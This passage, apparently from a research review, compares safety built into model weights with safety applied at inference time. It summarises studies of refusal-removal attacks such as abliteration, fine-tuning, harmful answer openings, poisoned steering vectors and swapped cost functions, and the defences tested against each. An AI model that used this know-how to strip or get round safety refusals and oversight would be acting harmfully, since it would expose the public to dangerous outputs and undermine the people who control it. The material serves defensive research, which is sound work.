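Labunets found that refusals with more varied openings were harder to remove. Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to give extended refusals, which describe the topic in neutral terms, decline, and then explain why the request is unethical. After abliteration, Llama 2 7B Chat and two small Qwen 2.5 models with this training refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% without it.

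Before the attack, the training lowered the models' MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then reduced the protected Llama model's score from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the ordinary version lost less than a point. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities. This is useful because an attacker who removes refusal also makes the model less capable.

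The result may also have a simpler cause. The attack looks for the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, where an ordinary model is about to refuse. A model trained on extended refusals is about to write a neutral overview, much as it would for a harmless question, so there may be less of a refusal signal to find there. An attack that looked elsewhere might do better. The judge also only decided whether each answer was safe, so a bland overview that never refused would have counted as a refusal.

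*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) hides the refusal signal without retraining the model. The method edits the parts of the network that write the refusal direction so that they write a small random vector, the alias, instead. It then corrects the later parts so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original signal. Truong measures the outcome with a refusal score, where higher means more refusal. After abliteration, Llama 3 8B scored 7.8 with aliases and 5.7 without them, while Gemma 2 9B scored −1.3 with aliases and −16.0 without them. Both models scored between 7 and 10 before any attack, so the protected Gemma model had still lost much of its tendency to refuse.

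Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by only 1.4 points for Llama, but it fell sharply for Gemma, from 56.2% to 33.6%. The rates of harmful answers Truong reports seem to come from models before abliteration, so it is hard to say what the higher scores mean in practice.

Kuo and colleagues' own method, abliteration-resistant tuning, follows TAR in rehearsing the attack during training. It abliterates the model in the layer where this helps the attacker most, then changes the original weights so that the abliterated version becomes less likely to give harmful answers. On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, this reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, again counting a success if any of many edits worked. The model also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

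On Llama 3.1 8B, the same training cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Adding it to TAR gave success rates of 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning, the best combination found. A defense against one of these attacks often fails to stop the other. Young cites earlier work that trained Llama 3 8B to keep refusing when an attacker deletes its refusal feature, which lowered that attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Hossain and colleagues included a model trained this way among the 21 they tested, and its worst-case score still exceeded 0.74.

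### Do newer models resist better?

Safety training has changed since researchers first described abliteration, and newer models might resist it without any special defence. The developer of one recent editing method claimed that deleting directions increasingly fails on the latest models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer model releases, using 972 harmful prompts and an automated judge of refusals.

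Young applied several direction-based edits and one optimization-based edit, which adjusts the weights until the network's outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. Every edit had the same search budget and the same limit on how far it could shift the model's first-word predictions on harmless prompts. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a positive number after an edit means more refusal survived in the newer model.

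| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimization-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The newer OLMo model resisted direction-based edits far better than its predecessor, but the optimization-based edit worked about equally well on both. In the larger Qwen pair, by contrast, the optimization-based edit lost more of its effect than the direction-based edits did. The newer Mistral model refused many more requests than its predecessor before editing, but the edits removed all of that advantage.

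Much of the variation could be chance. When Young repeated the edits on the small Qwen pair, the amount of refusal left in a single model typically varied by about 9 points between runs. Only the OLMo increase under direction-based edits exceeded this noise under both of Young's estimates of it. The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Gemma's average of +4.7 combines an increase of 49.3 points on malicious-code prompts Young compiled with a decrease of 6.8 points on the public sets.

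Some of the apparent resistance comes from a normalization step in the Gemma and OLMo models, not from safety training. This step leaves a standard direction-based edit incomplete. When Young corrected one of the edits for this, refusal in Gemma 4 31B fell by a further 19.9 points.

These results are for an attacker with a fixed budget, and other people have removed more of the refusals. A publicly shared edit of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's best edit of that model. For Qwen 3.8 27B the figures were 1.4% and 14.0%. So even the model that seemed to have gained the most resistance was already publicly available with almost all of its refusals removed.

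### Suppressing knowledge or never teaching it

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Kuo and colleagues argue that this is why the safeguards they tested failed, since an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing and doesn't need to teach it anything.

Unlearning methods go further and train a finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject, but this too may only hide what the model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states when it processes text on such a subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect. Those articles could hardly have taught the model the dangerous facts, so it must have kept them.

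O'Brien and colleagues compared this with filtering, which removes the dangerous material before training begins. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and their strictest filter discarded the documents containing terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but lost no unrelated abilities. They substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods could withstand. Training on Wikipedia did not change their knowledge of biological threats.

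A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. This weakness is less serious when the material is easy to find, because a person who can give the document to the model can also read it.

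Larger models may benefit more from filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared removing individual words and phrases with removing whole documents. With words and phrases removed, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was only about a thirtieth. After refusal training, the filtered models generalized better than the unfiltered one, which addresses the worry that a model has to know a subject to recognize and refuse questions about it.

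The newest results are less encouraging about how long the protection lasts. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical documents and then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. A filtered model with 1 billion parameters needed only about 0.1 million tokens to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. They raised this to 2.1 million tokens by adding suppression during training, adjusting the weights at regular intervals to make some of the removed documents less likely. General ability hardly suffered, although the model did somewhat worse on biology questions. With unlearning applied after training, the figure was only 0.15 million tokens.

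Even with suppression, the attacker's 2.1 million tokens are about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues report a much higher figure, 300 million tokens, but the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing. A model can probably improve at that by picking up the vocabulary and style before it learns many facts. *DETER* is therefore better evidence about which defence lasts longest than about how soon a filtered model would become dangerous.

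The same pattern appears in models that work with proteins instead of words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained without viral proteins did worse on tasks involving viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, and larger models needed more computing power to recover it.

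Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal sufficiently burdensome. Filtering the training data adds a burden that refusal training cannot, because the attacker has to find the missing material and train on it. Filtering works best for whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues find that it does not give lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. It can also fail within science, as one version did when researchers applied it to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

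Filtering also has to happen before release. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than 3 million a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using the copies they already have.

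## Is weight-level alignment more robust against the same attacker?

Weight-level alignment is usually more robust, because leaving out a steering signal takes almost no effort, while undoing training takes some work. The size of the advantage depends on what the attacker can access. An intruder who can edit only a settings file gains far less from a safety-trained model than from a base model that relies on steering. An operator who runs the model on their own computer can defeat either kind of safety, and training mainly increases the work required.

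### The four attackers compared

The table compares a system that gets all its safety from a signal with one that gets it all from training.

| Attacker | Source of safety | Work needed | What remains | Can the defender detect it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | signal | leave out or change a file | base model's behaviour, or worse after inversion | no | none for copies already released |
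| Operator | weights | fine-tune, abliterate or steer | most abilities, few refusals | no | none for copies already released |
| Supplier | signal | poison a vector, reward model or dataset | advertised effect plus a hidden one | sometimes, by testing | delete the file |
| Supplier | weights | publish an altered model | whatever the supplier left in | by comparison with the original, or by testing | return to the original model |
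| Intruder | signal | change a small file or setting | base model's behaviour, or worse | yes, if checks cover the signal and its settings | restore the file |
| Intruder | weights | replace the weight files | few refusals | yes, if checks cover the weights | restore the weights |
| Customer | signal | use an exposed control or token probabilities | base model's behaviour, or worse | partly, by checking requests and answers | withdraw the control |
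| Customer | weights | jailbreak, steer through token probabilities, or buy fine-tuning | varies with the attack | partly, by checking requests and answers | retrain, or add a filter |

For an operator, weight-level alignment differs from inference-time alignment mainly in how much effort it takes to remove. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the Llama 2 base model gave about ten times as many harmful answers as the safety-trained version under the same malicious instruction. An operator who only removes a signal therefore gains much less if the underlying model has safety training. But abliteration takes little effort, and an operator can often download a model that someone else has already edited.

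*TwinBreak* (2025) notes that an intruder or insider may gain the same full access to the weights. The company can at least look for changes, and *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that attacks on the weights leave permanent traces. A check that covers only the weight files would miss changes to the model's internal state.

Restoring a trusted copy of altered weights is a much surer repair than training them further. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed the refusal direction from the weights of five models, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6% on average. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions, where about one example in a thousand was a refusal. Refusals recovered to 61% on average, ranging from 45% to 86%, but almost all of the edit was still in the weights.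 A separate round of RLHF, using different data, raised refusals only to 7%.

Customers have the least access. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that steering-vector attacks generally require direct access to the model's hidden states or to the text generation process. A customer who can only enter text can't remove the safety signal, so both systems face ordinary jailbreaks.

### When the attacker controls how the model generates text

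Safety training changes the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, but someone who controls the software can override those changes. They can use a reversed reward, as in the idealized two-answer example, or unsafe guide models like those of Zhao and colleagues.

Controlling only the opening of an answer gives an attacker less power, especially over larger models. Kuo and colleagues started each answer with the same short, agreeable phrase. On BeaverTails requests, this raised the success rate from 13% to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and from 16% to 37% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Abliteration alone reached 59% on the smaller model, and the two attacks together reached 89%. The 59% and 89% figures count a request as answered if any of many edited versions of the model answered it. After SEAM training, which is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning, the combined rate on the smaller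 model was still 80%.

Weight-level alignment has the greatest advantage when an attacker can remove the safety signal but can't otherwise interfere with generation. An intruder with write access to one vector file could also replace the safety vector with one that suppresses refusals, and training protects the company much less against this than against deletion of the file.

### How close do experiments come to a fair comparison?

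A fair test would start from one base model, use the same safety data for both approaches, and let the same attacker tamper with each. A search up to early December 2026 found no such experiment, so the comparison above rests on separate studies with different models and measures. Three studies meet some of these conditions, but no attacker tampers with both systems in any of them.

Wang and colleagues compared their safety vector with two kinds of safety training by testing jailbreaks on their three specialized Llama 2 models. Attack success was at most 0.2% with the vector, 0.6% to 14.0% when 100 safe examples were added to the fine-tuning data, and 1.0% to 2.6% for models built on the fully safety-trained Chat version. However, the vector was derived from Llama 2-Chat, so it depended on the same earlier safety training as the Chat-based models. The attackers could only write prompts, so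 they could not alter the vector.

Chittepu and colleagues compared weight-level and inference-time alignment using the same base models and preference data, but without an attacker. Safe-RLHF, which trains the weights for helpfulness while limiting harm, achieved the best balance. Best-of-N with a calibrated safety penalty came close to the trained models. According to trained scoring models, it was more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler training method, and competitive on harmlessness. They also tested best-of-N with the safety penalty set to zero, which is effectively a removal attack. A complete comparison would require a similar effort to attack the Safe-RLHF model.

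The closest match is *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which turns a steering vector into a permanent edit of the weights. The method adjusts individual components rather than changing the whole internal state. It strengthens components whose average output points the same way as the vector, weakens those whose output points the opposite way and leaves those with little alignment unchanged.

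They tested Llama 2-Chat on harmful requests disguised by two automated jailbreaks, and separately on harmless requests that sound risky.

| Version of Llama 2-Chat 7B | Refuses jailbroken harmful requests | Refuses harmless but risky-sounding requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Strongest steering tested | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Edited weights | 88.1% | 66.4% |

The edited model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than the model under the strongest steering. With the edit, the 70-billion-parameter version refused 97.0% of the jailbroken requests, compared with 79.4% under the best steering, but its average accuracy on three ordinary tests fell from 51.8% to 35.7%.

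Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights on the positive examples used to make the vector, and the balance between safety and usefulness was similar to that of steering. The edit's results therefore don't show that safety works better simply because it is in the weights. The edit probably succeeded largely because of which components it changed. It leaves no separate vector for an intruder to remove, but an operator could still abliterate the edited model.

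### The case for inference-time methods

A developer can adjust a signal much faster than they can retrain a model. If users start sending riskier requests, for example, a developer who uses Chittepu and colleagues' method can recalibrate the safety penalty on a small set of new prompts.

Developers who rent a model through a company's interface may have no option other than inference-time defenses. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) places a separate safety system between the user and the model. This system either blocks a request or adds a risk report to the start of the prompt to help the model recognize a disguised attack. It reduced attack success and toxicity in the paper's tests, but those tests only cover attackers who can send requests, not those who can edit or remove the report.

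Some signals also protect against attacks that training handles poorly. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, present a method called Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA). It starts with a draft answer from the model and keeps the scores for every token at every position. It then repeatedly changes those scores in the direction that increases

ln p_base(y) + α · r(y)

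where a larger α gives the reward more weight, and adds a little random noise. This is the logarithm of the earlier rule for reward-guided decoding, with α in place of 1/β. Because SEA revises all positions together, a safety correction can appear late in the answer as well as at the beginning.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by starting the answers to 50 AdvBench requests with harmful words, using openings of three different lengths. With SEA, attack success against Llama 3.2 1B Instruct was 0% at every length. With best-of-N, it rose as the opening grew longer, and it rose more steeply for the Instruct model than for the base model. After a long harmful opening, most or all of best-of-N's candidate answers may continue in the same way.

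Zero successes in 50 requests is encouraging but imprecise, since a true success rate of 5.8% would produce no successes one time in twenty. The model is also very small. Lin and Zhang's method, which also uses the reward model's gradients, only about halved the success rate of a similar attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although their requests and judge were different.

SEA's results on ordinary AdvBench requests help show how much safety comes from the signal and how much from training. The table gives the share of answers a classifier judged harmful.

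| Llama 3.2 1B model | No signal | Best-of-64 | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with general instruction training | 65.96% | 43.85% | 5.58% |
| Instruct, with safety training | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.19% |

On these requests, the Instruct model without a signal was safer than the base model with SEA. If an attacker turned the whole method off, the harmful rate would be 65.96% for the base model and 0.77% for the Instruct model. The gap may be smaller for other models, since Llama 3 8B, which also had only general instruction training, had a harmful rate of 14.42% without a signal.

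Yuan and colleagues also removed the reward while keeping the rest of SEA, which raised the 1B base model's harmful rate from 5.58% to 19.62%. They attribute the remaining benefit to the random search, which explores more possible answers. They did not try reversing the reward, but the formula suggests this would move every position towards harm, so SEA's resistance to harmful openings depends on using the correct reward.

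### What "almost surely safe" guarantees

Some inference-time methods come with mathematical guarantees. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, assume a cost function that assigns each token a harm cost of zero or more. An answer is safe if its total cost stays within a budget d. In simplified form, their method keeps track of

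remaining budget = d − cost of the tokens so far

and gives a prohibitive penalty to any answer that exhausts the budget.

Suppose the budget is 10 and three tokens cost 3, 4 and 5. The remaining budget falls to 7, then 3, then −2, so the third token makes the answer unacceptable. This is stricter than limiting the average cost. If half of all answers cost nothing and half cost 20, the average meets the budget of 10, but half of the answers exceed it. Ji and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their method stays within the budget with probability one, as long as some way of generating answers does.

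The working version, InferenceGuard, searches a limited number of continuations and can fail to find a safe one. It kept 91.04% of answers within the budget for Alpaca 7B, which has no safety training, and 100% for Beaver 7B v3, which has had safety training. These rates come from the cost function, so they don't show whether people would judge the answers safe.

The guarantee also depends on the cost function. Suppose the function gives refusals a cost of 0 and harmful answers a cost of 14. With a budget of 10, the method rules out harmful answers. An attacker who swaps the two costs gets a system that rules out refusals, and the theorem applies equally to that system. Reversing the sign instead would create negative costs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

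Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work and note that adversarial manipulation remains a risk. A company could make the guarantee more useful by protecting the cost function, the budget and the search code with signatures and access controls, but an operator who runs the system can replace all three.

### Using both layers

Combining safety training with a protective signal covers some of the weaknesses of each. If an intruder deletes the signal, the training remains. If a customer supplies a harmful opening that gets past the training, a method like SEA may still correct the answer. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes another possible defense, a one-time edit to the weights that strengthens refusal and can be combined with steering or further training.

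The benefit of a second layer depends on whether the two layers fail on different requests. If each misses one harmful request in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if both miss the same requests, the second layer adds nothing. A vector taken from the model's own safety training may miss the same requests as that training, so a separately trained reward model or output checker is probably a better second layer.

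Two layers give less protection against a hostile signal. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' poisoned vectors worked on models that otherwise refused most harmful requests, so users need to test a downloaded vector even if the underlying model is safe. A steering library also gives attackers another target, so a company that adds one should protect it as carefully as the weights. An operator who wants harmful answers can leave the signal out and attack the trained model directly, so the signal adds almost no work for them.
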